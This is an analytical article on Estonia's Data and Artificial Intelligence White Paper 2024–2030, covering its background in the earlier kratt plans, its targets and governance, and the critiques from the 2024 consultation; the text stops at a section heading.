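# Estonia's Data and Artificial Intelligence White Paper 2024–2030

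## Estonian AI policy before the white paper, 2018–2023

The Data and Artificial Intelligence White Paper 2024–2030 (*Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat*) is an Estonian government policy paper that sets goals for managing data, using artificial intelligence (AI) and keeping public trust in both. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications led the writing, together with the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Education and Research and the Government Office. The paper is not a law, and its practical steps are in two short action plans attached to it.

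Digital Watch's *Estonia*, a country profile by a digital policy observatory, describes the white paper as Estonia's main national reference point on AI governance. Most of Estonia's administration was already online when the country turned to AI. Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium's *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*, the AI action plan that forms the white paper's first annex, puts the share of public services that are digital at 99%. AI was rare in those services in 2018, when four public bodies had carried out four AI projects between them. By the time of the white paper, the ministry counted more than 130.

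### Kratts and Bürokratt

In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a creature that does its master's work. The government adopted the word for AI applications that each perform one kind of task. Estonian World, an English-language news outlet, roughly translated the word as "gremlin" or "goblin". Officially, a kratt is a practical application, built on a software algorithm, that acts autonomously, can learn, and does something a person would traditionally do.

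Most kratts are modest administrative tools, judging by the examples in the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). The Agricultural Registers and Information Board uses satellite data to detect whether fields have been mowed. The Tax and Customs Board uses a model to look for fraud in VAT refund claims. The Unemployment Insurance Fund's OTT tool estimates a client's chance of finding work within six months and shows which circumstances affect that chance most.

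The first national AI plan, in 2019, asked the ministry to work out how different public bodies' AI applications could operate together, with one shared interface for citizens. The Bürokratt concept followed in 2020 and described a network of virtual assistants through which people would use public services. IRCAI's *Bürokratt* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of AI projects, mentions both text and voice interaction. On a slide, Ott Velsberg, an official at the ministry, gave the goal as making Estonia the first country where people can handle their business with the state through a chat kratt.

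Public bodies took up a version closer to an ordinary chatbot, which an organisation adds to its own website or application. Eight institutions used it when the ministry drafted the white paper. The National Audit Office of Estonia counted ten in May 2025, after more than €6 million had been spent on development. It observed that the quality of the chatbot's answers depends largely on how much work each organisation puts into training it.

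### The two kratt plans

Work on the first plan began in 2018. An expert group under the ministry and the Government Office presented its proposals in May 2019, and on 25 July the cabinet adopted a plan to carry them out. *Estonia’s national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (Government of Estonia, 2019) covers the public sector, private firms, research and education, and the legal environment, with at least €10 million in funding over three years. e-Estonia, which promotes the country's digital state, gave the goal as 50 AI use cases by 2020.

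Much of the public-sector part dealt with staffing, procurement, funding and data. The ministry was to prepare to create chief data officer posts, train officials to procure AI, and find money for pilot projects with a higher than average chance of failure. It was also to commission core components that agencies could take from one another and train further on their own data. The expert group also wanted funding rules changed so that agencies would plan AI as ongoing development instead of a one-off project, and so that every new IT system would produce data fit for later AI use. Some of the supporting structure followed quickly, including a Data Governance Competence Centre that opened in 2021 to assist public bodies, according to AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service.

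The €10 million was money already available, not an estimate of what the work needed, and many of the action items had no budget listed. Where the government did give figures, they were higher for research than for administration. Three research groups shared €1.5 million a year, and STACC, a competence centre for machine learning and data science, could receive up to €3 million. The estimate for AI projects in government agencies was at least €500,000 over 2019–2020.

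The second plan, called *Kratikava 2022–2023* in Estonian, had a budget of €20 million over two years. Its planned annual spending was roughly triple that of the first plan, which ran for three years. It continued to promote AI in public services and added more support for companies that were ready to develop and test their own solutions. Data had also become a separate strand of AI policy by then. According to *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), the plan's entry in the OECD's policy database, the ministries wanted to improve the quality of data and make it easier to find and reuse.

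According to Digital Watch's *Estonia’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023*, the strategy aimed to raise the number of AI solutions in public institutions from 80 to 130 by 2023, and the number of institutions using AI from 40 to 60. The ministry also wanted 40 open-source components, the launch of Bürokratt, and 1,800 open datasets, up from 709.

Most of this happened, at least on paper. The ministry reported more than 130 projects and over 60 reusable components, and data.europa.eu (2025), the EU's open data portal, found over 1,800 datasets on the Estonian portal in 2024. But the ministry also said that the components age quickly and that only a few are easy to reuse. Its officials wrote that agencies often ran AI projects on top of their normal duties, partly at night, and that funding to maintain the results was not always secure. The expert group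 had warned against one-off projects in 2019, but they were still the usual way of working in 2023.

### What the figure of 130 counts

Estonian World reported 16 kratts when the e-Estonia Council, the government committee for digital development, approved the first plan in June 2019. *KrattAI* (Fourtané, 2020) put the number of active solutions at about 30 a year later. There were 80 at the start of the second plan, and the ministry's total was above 130 at the end of the period.

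The number of organisations behind those projects is less certain. The ministry's AI action plan gives more than 65 in its introduction but 60 in its section on the public sector, which was also the target for 2023. The auditors found 53 organisations on the public list of kratts at kratid.ee, 35 of them state authorities.

That list had not been updated for two to three years when the National Audit Office of Estonia examined it. It mixed tools in daily use with one-off products, unfinished work and systems that agencies had since retired. Several specialists told the auditors that many entries were not AI, mainly because the systems could not learn. The office therefore surveyed ministries and other large organisations itself. Of the 58 it contacted, 48 replied, and 20 of those had built something with AI. Together, these 20 had fewer than 30 solutions in active use.

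This does not refute the ministry's number, because a completed project is different from a tool in use and the survey did not reach every body on the list. The auditors also required a system to learn, which is stricter than the EU AI Act definition they quote, under which a system "may" adapt after deployment. But 130 is best read as a measure of how often Estonian agencies tried AI, and it is weak evidence of how much they kept or what they gained.

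The government had promised a yearly overview of the first plan, and the second was to end with a full analysis of its results. In May 2025 the auditors found that the ministry had never prepared a report on how it carried out its AI plans. The OECD entry, which Estonia's national contact point added two months later, lists the second plan as evaluated, with results that are not public. Without a public evaluation, outsiders cannot check what the €30 million achieved.

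### The diagnosis of 2022–2023

In early 2024 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications (Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium) circulated a 59-page version of the white paper, *Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat 2024-2030*, for comment. It includes a survey of the field in 2022–2023, whose findings on data are considerably worse than the number of projects would suggest.

Only 8% of state bodies had adopted the data description standard, the common way of recording what a dataset contains, and only 28% had mapped all the data they held. Fewer than half had put anyone in charge of data, and 32% had set long-term goals for it. In most databases, staff dealt with quality problems only after the problems surfaced. An office can tolerate the quirks of its own register for years, but they start to matter when someone wants to use the data outside the service that collected it.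 The ministry named AI as one such use.

The ministry also estimated that Estonia lacked about 12,200 people in data-related roles, some 400 of them in central government. Nearly a third of public-sector posts in data analysis and monitoring were vacant.

According to the 2023 edition of DESI, the EU's index of the digital economy and society, 5.2% of Estonian companies used AI. The ministry put the starting level for the public sector at 3% of organisations, and in the same document placed Estonia at the forefront of the world in public-sector AI. Both statements can be true only because public-sector use of AI was also low in other countries.

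Public-sector organisations also made little use of two services that Estonia had built to protect trust. The data tracker (*andmejälgija*) shows people which authorities have used their personal data, and 70% of public-sector organisations neither used it nor planned to. The consent service (*nõusolekuteenus*) lets people allow the state to share their data with a named service provider, and 89% of the organisations neither used it nor planned to. The public had shown more interest than the administration, giving consent more than 350,000 times, and 21 private-sector information systems had connected to the service.

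Estonia had made its most visible progress in open data. In five years it climbed from second to last in Europe to third in the EU's index of open data maturity, while the volume of its open data grew more than 44-fold. The ministry estimated the data economy, meaning the value of collecting, processing and using data, at 10.5% of GDP, the highest share in Europe and second in the world to the United States. That estimate is based on what companies spend on data work, plus allowances for intermediate consumption and profit, so it reflects spending at least as much as the benefits of using data.

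Estonia's high ranking in open data seems to have depended on a minority of institutions. Only 36% of state bodies had published any open data, 43% checked whether their data was up to date, and about a fifth tried to find out what re-users needed. The ministry does not name the survey behind these percentages, so it is hard to judge how many bodies answered or how they understood the questions. Still, the percentages are consistently low. Estonia had good central tools and a small group of active agencies, but most of the administration had yet to follow them.

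### One document for data and AI

Before 2024 the ministry had separate plans for open data, data management, language technology, privacy technologies and the "real-time economy", in which business data moves automatically between firms and the state, in addition to the kratt plans. No single document brought together the goals, bottlenecks and measures for data and AI, and the ministry gave this as its reason for writing the white paper.

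The diagnosis is a stronger argument for merging data and AI policy than the ministry's own explanation. If an agency does not know what data it holds, a plan that pays for AI projects will produce pilots, but the obstacle to using them widely will fall under a separate plan. Both kratt plans had already included data measures for this reason. Statistikaamet (2024), the national statistics office, welcomed the decision to combine the two fields and described the result as a kind of explanatory memorandum to the action plans.

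The white paper occupies a middle position among Estonian planning documents:

| Document | Period | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia 2035 | to 2035 | Long-term national strategy |
| Digital Agenda 2030 | to 2030 | Development plan for the digital society |
| Data and AI White Paper | 2024–2030 | Medium-term direction for data and AI |
| AI action plan | 2024–2026 | Activities, deadlines and money for AI |
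| Data action plan | 2024–2025 | Activities and deadlines for data |

According to *Estonia's Digital Agenda 2030* (2025), the Digital Agenda aims for public services built around events in a person's life or a company's business, and for an "AI-powered government". The ministry carries it out through multi-year programmes, such as Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium's *Digiühiskonna programm aastateks 2023–2026* (2024). Riigikontroll's *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (2025), the Estonian original of the audit, names another development plan, the one for research, innovation and enterprise, among the documents that guide AI work.

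EU law also applies in this area and, unlike the white paper, is binding. The ministry took four EU laws into account when drafting the paper: the Open Data Directive, the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the AI Act. The first three are meant to make data easier to access and reuse, and the AI Act is meant to ensure that AI systems on the European market are safe and respect fundamental rights. The ministry largely shared these aims. It also wanted Estonian officials to make sure in Brussels that the detailed requirements would not create unnecessary paperwork for the country's agencies and firms. It adopted the target from the EU's Digital Decade programme that 75% of companies should use AI by 2030.

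In practice, the hierarchy of documents was less orderly than the table suggests. One of the first tasks in the data action plan, *Andmete tegevuskava 2024–2025* (2024), was to revise the Digital Agenda to agree with the white paper, even though the white paper was supposed to be subordinate to the Agenda. The Government Office (Riigikantselei) objected in a letter of March 2024, *Tagasiside andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamatule ning seonduvatele tegevusplaanidele*. It accepted that data and AI needed central coordination, because the understanding of both had changed so much since the Digital Agenda, and it considered a white paper a good format for agreeing on common positions across ministries. But it argued that this white paper both elaborated the Digital Agenda and depended on its being rewritten, and that it set goals and indicators that belonged in documents with funding.

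## What the white paper proposes: goals, targets and governance

The Data and Artificial Intelligence White Paper 2024–2030 aims for Estonia to lead the world in both its data economy and the quality of its public administration. The goals and figures below come from the early 2024 consultation text by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and its partners, and the final version may differ in places.

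The ministries divided the work into three sub-fields. The data sub-field covers the state and the economy, and its goal is for Estonia to have the world's largest data economy as a share of GDP. The goal of the AI sub-field, whose Estonian title roughly means "kratt-powered state and society", is for Estonia to be a leading user of AI. The goals of the trust sub-field are secure digital services, protection for people's rights and continued public confidence in the digital state.

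Each sub-field corresponds to a goal in *Estonia's Digital Agenda 2030*: "data-driven governance and reuse of data", "AI-powered government" and "human-centric digital government". The Agenda mainly concerns the state's own use of data, but the ministries extended its goals to companies and the wider public.

### Nine measures for 2030

The consultation text has three headline measures for each sub-field. "TBC", to be confirmed, is the ministries' own marking.

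| Sub-field | Measure | Starting level | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data economy as a share of GDP | 10.5% | 15% |
| Data | Firms using big data | 10% | 75% |
| Data | Public bodies at data maturity level 4 | 0% | 50% |
| AI | Public-sector efficiency gain, in euros | TBC | TBC |
| AI | Public bodies using AI | 3% | 75% |
| AI | Firms using AI | 5.2% | 75% |
| Trust | People with basic data literacy | Not available | 80% |
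| Trust | People who avoid private services because of data or AI concerns | Not available | TBC |
| Trust | People who avoid public services because of data or AI concerns | Not available | TBC |

Three of the nine measures have no target, and four have no starting level. These gaps are in the measures of benefit and trust. Every measure of how many organisations use data or AI has both a target and a starting level.

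The missing efficiency figure matters most because the 75% target counts any public body that uses at least one AI technology, whether that is a chatbot few people open or a fraud model that runs every day. The earlier count of 130 projects had the same weakness. The ministries wanted to put a euro value on lighter workloads, automated processes and decisions that waste fewer resources, but had not yet worked out how.

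### Data-based state and economy

The estimate of the data economy is based on spending, so companies could bring Estonia closer to the 15% target by spending more on data work, even if they gained little from it. The big data measure is also loose, because it includes any firm that analyses data from any source, itself or through a contractor. The starting level of 10% may reflect a narrower definition, since Council of the EU figures show 25.6% of Estonian firms using data analytics.

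The main measure for public bodies is a maturity scale on which level 4 means "managed". An assessor would look at an organisation's processes, skills and compliance with requirements, and how these change over time. The ministry planned to develop the full assessment method in 2024–2025, so the starting level of zero cannot have been measured with it.

Much of the proposed work was basic administration. Each public body would write a long-term data and AI strategy, name the people responsible for publishing data and report on publication every year. Staff would check data quality at collection to avoid having to clean the data later. The ministry's short survey at the end of 2022 had found that the main obstacles were a lack of practical skills and little systematic organisation. That survey seems to be the source of many of the percentages in the white paper's diagnosis.

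The ministries wanted all state data to be findable on the national data portal, including restricted data, whose use would still be subject to access limits. They also wanted Estonia to be in the top five of both the EU and OECD open data rankings. Local government had the furthest to go. Only 116 of its 2,232 information holders (bodies required to publish public information) had put open data on the portal.

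Two of the plans went well beyond routine administration. The first was a virtual assistant for officials and decision-makers, which would search for information on a problem, analyse it and suggest possible solutions or scenarios. Agencies would also normally publish the data behind their decisions. The second plan was a national data marketplace, where people and companies could, among other things, sell state-held data. The ministries left open which data people and companies could sell and on what terms.

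### The reporting example

The ministries promised to cut the administrative burden on companies by at least 70% from its 2023 level, and they set the same target for citizens. They plan to do this by asking for each piece of information once and reusing it wherever the law allows.

Together, 32 Estonian agencies require more than 400 reports from companies, with over 60,000 data fields in total. Under the plan, a company would record the necessary information once in its business software, along with the transaction. The software would then assemble the data and send it to the right agency over X-tee, the data exchange system that connects Estonian organisations. Agencies would first have to agree on what each field means, because the existing descriptions of state databases are too general for this. They would also need systems that can receive the data.

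Statistics Estonia, the Tax and Customs Board and the central bank had already tried the first part of this with labour reporting. In the project *Aruandlus 3.0* (Reporting 3.0), they reduced more than 400 data fields to 32.

That is an impressive result, but labour reporting's 400 fields are less than 1% of the 60,000. To remove 70% of all fields, agencies would have to eliminate about 42,000, and the labour project eliminated roughly 370. Labour reporting was probably also a favourable case, because several agencies need similar facts about the same employees. Reports on unrelated subjects may overlap much less.

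Counting fields does not measure burden very well, though. A field takes a company almost no work if its software fills it in automatically, so the burden could fall by 70% with many more than 18,000 fields left. The ministries did not explain how they would measure the cut, and fewer than half of state bodies measured administrative burden. The ministries cited a 2020 study's estimate that the real-time economy could save over 14 million working hours a year, equal to 7,000 full-time jobs, or about €200 million. When the ministries wrote the consultation text, 20 of the 32 agencies had joined the steering group for the new reporting system.

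### AI in the state and society

The white paper set the goal that by 2030 people could handle all their business with the public sector through AI tools and a network of chat kratts, using any common device or channel and without special knowledge. This would extend the Bürokratt idea to every public service. The ministries also wanted AI to help people through major life and business events.

The white paper also has plans for particular fields. In health care, AI would help prevent disease and plan treatment. In schools, it would assess some of pupils' work and help teachers prepare individual materials. The ministries wanted to integrate AI into security and national defence to make the country more resilient to threats and crises. They cited a finding that 77% of residents felt positive about the growing use of AI to automate routine tasks, a narrower question than whether residents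 supported AI in classrooms or defence.

The ministries did not explain the starting level of 3% for public bodies. They counted AI projects in 60 organisations, which is about 3% of 2,000, so the total may well include the many small information holders in local government. If it does, reaching 75% would mean introducing AI in well over a thousand organisations, and experience from ministries and large agencies would be of limited help.

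The 5.2% figure for companies covers only those with more than ten employees. The Council of the EU later put the share at 13.9%. AI use would have to grow more than fourteenfold from 5.2% to reach the 75% target. That target is much harder to reach for AI alone than for digital technology in general, because 60.6% of Estonian firms already used at least one of AI, cloud computing and data analytics in the same EU figures.

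To help companies, the ministries proposed support for start-ups, joint projects with universities and free components such as a tool that takes meeting minutes. Tax breaks were also a possibility. The economic argument was that the ministries expected AI to help Estonian companies reach the country's target of 110% of the EU level of nominal labour productivity by 2030. The ministries also wanted at least three top-level AI research centres in Estonia.

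Language technology has its own chapter, because AI systems can easily serve a small language poorly. The ministries proposed a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others can build applications) that would take account of Estonian language and culture. They also planned a data set of 15 billion Estonian words for training and evaluating language models, and legal changes to let developers share and process text and speech for this purpose. Sign language was a separate task, with about 300 hours of material to collect each year.

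### Trustworthy AI and data

Basic data literacy is the only measure in the trust sub-field with a target. The ministries adapted the target from the EU goal that 80% of people aged 16 to 74 should have at least basic digital skills. A survey would ask what people had done in the previous three months in five areas: communication, analysis, problem-solving, data management and safety. Data literacy had no baseline, but 62.6% of Estonians had at least basic digital skills, according to the Council of the EU.

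The other two measures would come from surveys of people who had avoided a service because they did not trust it, or because of how it used AI or personal data. Asking about behaviour can reveal problems that asking about trust in the state would miss, since people may report high trust and still avoid a service. But it could understate distrust of public services, because people who need a benefit or a permit often cannot get it elsewhere.

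### The data tracker and the consent service

The Information System Authority (RIA), the agency in charge of the state's information systems, develops the two main tools for giving people control over their data.

People can open the data tracker on the state portal eesti.ee. Thirteen central government information systems used it, but no local governments did. The consent service, which exchanges data through X-tee, is for organisations that have no other legal basis for using someone's data. X-tee had 1,332 member organisations, including 1,017 businesses, so the service could reach far more organisations than it did. According to the ministries, no other country had created the conditions for either tool to work across the whole state.

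The technology existed, but most public-sector organisations had no plans to use either tool. The ministries proposed new features, help for agencies and a clear legal basis for each tool. They also wanted to combine the two in a "digital twin", a single place where people could see how the state uses their data, manage permissions, and change or end digital services. But the white paper sets no target for how many agencies should join. If the tracker covers only some databases, people may wrongly take an empty record to mean that nobody has looked at their data.

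### Rules for algorithms and automated decisions

The ministries proposed a transparency standard for AI systems that would require public bodies to explain the purpose and basic workings of any algorithm they use in decision-making or important services. Estonia has since launched a public algorithm registry, according to an Estonian statement in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

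Agencies would also get a standard impact assessment, with guidance, for examining an algorithm's possible effects. An AI sandbox would let public bodies and companies check a system's accuracy, quality and risks with experts, and have people try it in a controlled setting before its wider release. The experts would also advise them on complying with the EU AI Act. The sandbox and the ministry's advisory service for AI projects had begun before the white paper, but knowledge of how to handle AI's possible harms was still limited in the public and private sectors.

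The ministries planned a framework for overseeing algorithms under the AI Act and other laws. The supervisory authorities would cooperate and have the technical skills and resources to carry out this oversight. A joint project with Lithuania in 2024–2026 was to identify and reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination in public-sector systems.

The largest proposed legal change concerned automated decisions. Several Estonian laws already allowed particular agencies to automate certain decisions, but no general rules existed. The ministries proposed to amend the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how authorities deal with people, to set general conditions for automated decisions and other official acts. They did not spell out those conditions, including whether a person could ask an official to review an automated decision. This omission is serious because the plan would put AI into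 most public bodies.

None of the nine headline measures covers these safeguards, so officials could report how many public bodies used AI without knowing how many had assessed its effects or published an explanation of it.

### Which risks the ministries named

The white paper lists threats including data leaks, data manipulation, discrimination, invasion of privacy and a resulting loss of trust in the state. It also raises the concern that automated decisions will become less transparent and leave people less free to decide for themselves. Elsewhere the ministries mention deepfakes, fraud, the use of AI to manipulate people, and kratts' growing ability to make complex decisions without human involvement or control. They repeat a forecast that up to 300 million jobs could disappear in developed countries. They also expect large language models to reduce demand for software developers in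 Estonia, so they propose retraining IT specialists for data work.

The white paper lists EU regulation first among the threats, which the ministries feared could impose unreasonable duties and hold back innovation. Yet many of the safeguards they proposed were ways of applying the EU's AI Act. These positions are compatible if Estonia can keep the rules narrow and clear, as the ministries hoped, but the white paper gives little guidance on what to do when a safeguard slows a project down.

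The ministries also did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI systems could pursue goals their users never intended, or that people could use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Nor did they discuss dependence on a few foreign suppliers of AI models, although cultural and linguistic independence was one reason for wanting an Estonian model. The white paper includes a plan to use AI in national defence but does not discuss the particular dangers of military AI. A small country that mostly uses other people's models may reasonably leave some of these problems to the EU or larger states, but dependence on suppliers and AI-assisted cyberattacks are harder to leave to others because they would directly affect Estonia's own public services.

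### Who would do what

The ministry would lead two steering groups, one for data and one for AI, with members from other ministries, important data agencies and partners outside government. The groups would monitor the work and update the action plans every year. The deputy secretaries-general responsible for each field, who are senior ministry officials, would approve the contents and make sure the resources were available. The data steering group would review progress twice a year. The ministry would report once a year to the committees that oversee two larger development plans, and to the public at an open meeting.

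A new state data architect would oversee the value and management of public-sector data as a whole. The architect would also lead the effort to collect data only once, which agencies cannot easily do alone when several ask for the same information under different definitions.

Agencies would get practical help from competence centres, which serve the whole government, and from support units that work closer to them. Competence centres at Statistics Estonia and RIA already helped agencies with data management and analysis. The ministries wanted to guarantee the centres' basic funding and add one for data and AI that would bring together the public sector, companies and researchers. Each ministry and the bodies under it would have at least one support unit. Every public body would prepare a plan for adopting AI, and each ministry would have a person responsible for AI by 2025.

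Estonia already had some of this in place. According to data.europa.eu, it has a network of more than 600 public-sector data experts and a steering group of data stewards. The plan still required a lot from an administration already short of data analysts, and it would bind agencies only if backed by a law or a budget decision. The ministries nevertheless expected the need for central support in data management to decline between 2026 and 2030 as agencies improved. That left about two years to create the new roles, train people for them and develop the method for measuring their effect.

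## The consultation of January to March 2024

While it was still drafting, Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium ran two omnibus surveys (polls that cover several topics at once) for the AI action plan, with 2,150 residents in total. It asked them about their hopes and fears regarding AI and their use of machine translation. The ministry also interviewed 220 specialists and other interested people from universities, companies and the public sector.

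This early work informed the ministry about attitudes to AI, but it did not test the white paper's targets or its division of labour. It also provided no baseline for the trust measures, for which the ministry still had to design a separate survey.

According to the 59-page consultation text, every ministry had already added to the white paper and commented on it, as had universities, companies, science parks and the IT industry association ITL. These contributors still disagreed about a lot in the letters that followed.

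### Who received the text, and when

On 30 January 2024 the ministry sent the white paper and its action plans to Statistics Estonia, which replied on 14 February. On 19 February the ministry opened a wider round of consultation by emailing 32 organisations (Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium, *Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat ning tehisintellekti ja andmete tegevuskavad*, 2024). They included the Government Office, all ten other ministries, four universities, the Academy of Sciences and the association of cities and municipalities. The email also went to associations representing employers, small businesses, start-ups and the machinery industry, and to the Estonian Human Rights Centre and Open Knowledge Estonia, which promotes open data.

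Statistics Estonia was not on the list of recipients, presumably because it had already replied. Neither the Data Protection Inspectorate nor RIA, which developed the data tracker and the consent service, was on it either. The Inspectorate must have received the text another way, because the Government Office's letter of 7 March mentions its comments, along with those of Statistics Estonia and the Ministry of Finance.

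An official factsheet dates the white paper's publication to January 2024. This probably refers to the version that the ministry sent out on 30 January. The text was not finished then, since the Government Office was still calling it a draft in March and asking for more work on it.

### Statistics Estonia's letter of 14 February

Statistics Estonia coordinates data management across the public sector, so it had practical experience of much of what the white paper covers. In its letter, signed by director general Urmet Lee, the agency questioned how the ministry had reached its conclusions.

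The white paper often gave figures without sources. Statistics Estonia said that readers could not judge whether the methods behind the data market estimates and the survey results for public bodies were sound. The 59-page text gives no source for its statement that open data makes up 49% of all data processed. On a single page, it says that 110 information holders had published open data on the national portal by the end of 2023, and then that 116 had done so in local government alone. It also says that 28% of state bodies had mapped all their data but that 58% lacked a complete overview, which would leave 42% with one. Without sources, readers cannot tell whether different dates or survey questions explain these mismatches.

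Statistics Estonia was more worried about the conclusions the ministry had drawn from these figures. If the ministry had misdiagnosed the problem, the state would spend money on the wrong one, and even good work would achieve little. The draft also offered no alternatives to its solutions, which could give the impression that none existed. Statistics Estonia asked the ministry to test the main problems in separate consultations, set out several possible solutions and only then fill in the action plans.

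It added that good practice was to send such a document formally to as many affected bodies as possible, and not to rely on informal talks. White papers are uncommon in Estonia and have no settled procedure, so the risk of missing an important view was higher than usual. The email of 19 February largely met this objection, though the ministry may have already planned to send it.

#### Institutions and money

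The draft did not examine whether existing measures had worked. It also did not describe how responsibilities were divided, how central and local government differed, or why work that crosses ministries is hard to finance. Statistics Estonia warned that without this analysis, some of the proposed activities could make the problems worse.

Its main example was the competence centres. The action plan set aside about €7 million for them, but the white paper did not make clear which institutions these were. Statistics Estonia itself was coordinating data management without base funding. It asked the ministry to strengthen the existing bodies before creating a new centre, because few agencies had found staff with the right skills and the state budget was tight.

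This advice would have benefited Statistics Estonia, but it is hard to fault, given the shortage of data analysts the ministry itself had found. The 59-page text names the hosts of the existing centres and promises base funding, but it does not say where the money would come from.

#### The 70% target and the share of GDP

In its letter, Statistics Estonia singled out two of the targets. One was the 70% cut in the administrative burden on citizens. Statistics Estonia asked what data the ministry had used to set the baseline, since, according to the document that set the target, many agencies did not measure burden systematically. A percentage cut from an unknown level cannot be checked, so the question was more an objection to the target than a request for detail.

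The other was the size of the data economy. Statistics Estonia called any attempt to express it as a share of GDP highly speculative, and said the method was not yet mature enough for the national accounts. This is a serious criticism of the white paper's first headline measure, because Statistics Estonia is the agency that calculates the country's GDP.

Both targets are still in the 59-page text. Tartu Ülikool's *Eesti andmemajanduse turuväärtuse hindamise metoodika* (August 2024) sets out a more detailed method for estimating the data economy's market value, and includes a prototype dashboard and a procedure for updating its figures. Statistics Estonia had found this kind of work missing, but it came half a year after the ministry chose 15% of GDP as its target.

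#### Law, definitions and public support

Statistics Estonia also said that the white paper did not mention official statistics, and asked for them to be included. Official statistics are a large data service, and problems in them often reveal poor data management at earlier stages. Statistics Estonia asked for priorities for at least the first two years, with a procedure for revising them. It also wanted a single Estonian data policy, perhaps as an annex, setting out the country's positions at home and in the EU.

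Statistics Estonia wrote that wider use of private companies' data in official statistics would require changes to several laws, and that both companies and some state agencies opposed those changes. It thought the draft concentrated on the state as a provider of services and said too little about the state's role in writing the rules for such disputes. It also wanted the training plans to include lawyers who understand AI and data.

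Other, smaller requests were to explain terms such as "data economy", "data altruism" and "state data architect" in the glossary, and to add the government's administrative policy programme for 2024–2027 to the list of related plans. The 59-page text does neither, possibly because the ministry sent it out only days after the letter.

In its letter, Statistics Estonia proposed defining AI with an EU wording in which a system works towards objectives that humans have defined. The ministry did not adopt the proposal. It had used the OECD's 2023 definition, which also covers implicit objectives, and the published AI action plan keeps that definition. The EU had by then moved in the same direction, and the final AI Act also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives".

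Statistics Estonia ended its letter by questioning the white paper's assumption that society would readily go along with its goals. The agency had found in its own work that this could not be taken for granted. It wrote that people's attitudes to data processing needed as much attention as their technical skills. Otherwise, the vision could remain an ambition of officials that neither the public nor companies identified with.

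### The Government Office's letter of 7 March

The Government Office (Riigikantselei) is one of the four bodies named on the front of the white paper, yet it responded much as an outside reviewer would. In a letter signed by State Secretary Taimar Peterkop, it called the draft a very good start and supported central coordination. It particularly liked the plan for measurable data quality requirements, which it expected to make automation easier and give the cabinet better data for its decisions. But it wanted drafting to continue until the paper had wider acceptance.

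Its main request was for priorities. The draft treated too many activities as equally important, which gave officials no basis for choosing when money ran short. The Government Office proposed concentrating on four things:

- getting agencies to adopt AI tools that already exist, starting with easy tasks such as taking minutes and gathering information;
- raising state data to a standard at which systems can reuse it automatically;
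- finding a legal and technical way to combine data from different state sources quickly, while protecting personal data;
- asking people and companies for as little information as possible.

It would also have ranked activities by their direct effect on users. Connecting Bürokratt to the data portal would rank above a new management model for data, because people could use the connection at once, while the model would have no effect until agencies applied it.

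Statistics Estonia also asked for priorities, but its own differed from the Government Office's. It wanted secure funding for guidance, standards and advice, most of which users never see. The Government Office's list depends on the same work, since the office regarded good data as a precondition for any AI solution. Riigikontroll later found that poor data quality was one of the main obstacles. A ranking by direct effect would help in choosing among chatbots and portals, but it could easily leave the work that makes them reliable underfunded.

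The Government Office had a stronger case on bureaucracy. Several activities consisted of appointing people, writing plans and submitting reports, which fits poorly with the goal of automation. The Office suggested leaving supporting tasks, such as running working groups, out of the action plans, because listed tasks become obligations even if they turn out not to matter.

It also encouraged the ministry to use kratts for some of the checking, for example by analysing employees' work to assess their data skills. The letter does not discuss the safeguards this would need. The EU AI Act treats systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so the idea could itself create a good deal of paperwork.

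The letter's final request was for a much shorter text. The draft was nearly 60 pages long, had few illustrations, and made similar points in several places. The chapter on international trends did not explain how the ministry had chosen them.

### The dispute over legal status

The Ministry of Finance found the white paper's legal status unclear and questioned how it fitted with existing plans. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry, like Statistics Estonia, complained of undefined terms and missing measures.

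The status problem is clearest in the white paper's fifth chapter, titled "development programme". In Estonian budgeting, a programme is a document with a fixed structure and funding attached. The Government Office wrote that a programme of that kind did not belong in a white paper and was not among the programmes under the Digital Agenda. If the ministry meant something looser, the chapter's purpose was unclear. In either case, setting goals and indicators outside the regular planning documents would create a second chain of management.

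A white paper cannot give agencies money, so the Government Office saw its value in the discussions behind it and the agreement they could produce. By that standard the draft was unfinished, because important ministries and agencies still disagreed about its contents.

The planned revision of the Digital Agenda was meant to remove part of the overlap. The draft *Andmete tegevuskava 2024–2025* gave the economic affairs ministry, the justice ministry and Statistics Estonia until the second quarter of 2024 to finish the revision. That left them under four months after the Government Office's letter to rewrite the Agenda to match a paper that was still in dispute.

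### Approval and later changes

It is unclear who approved the white paper, when or in what form. A cabinet decision would show that the other ministries had accepted its goals, which publication by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications alone would not. The ministry does not appear to have published a response to the letters, and it is uncertain how much it revised the white paper after March 2024.

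The white paper became working policy. The ministry describes its AI action plan as supporting the white paper's goals from 2024 onwards, and data.europa.eu reported that Estonia had introduced a data white paper with goals to 2030.

The action plan also gives some indication of which comments the ministry agreed with. Its first goal for the public sector is to reduce manual work through automation. The weaknesses it lists include data that is not good enough for automatic reuse, the lack of agreed quality criteria or a deadline for meeting them, and the difficulty of combining data from different databases. These closely match the Government Office's priorities, but they may not be a response to its letter, since the Government Office had also helped to prepare the plan.

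## The 2024–2026 action plan and what has been carried out

The AI action plan covers 2024–2026, the first three of the seven years for which the white paper sets goals. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications chose the shorter period so that it could respond faster to changes in the technology. For each activity, the plan gives an expected result and usually a responsible body, a deadline and a budget. It is also Estonia's national AI strategy, which the EU's coordinated plan on AI asks each member state to have.

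The data action plan for 2024–2025 has the same role for data management. However, some important data measures, including work on the data tracker and the consent service, are in the AI plan. The data plan ran until December 2025, and it is unclear whether the government renewed it.

### The €85 million

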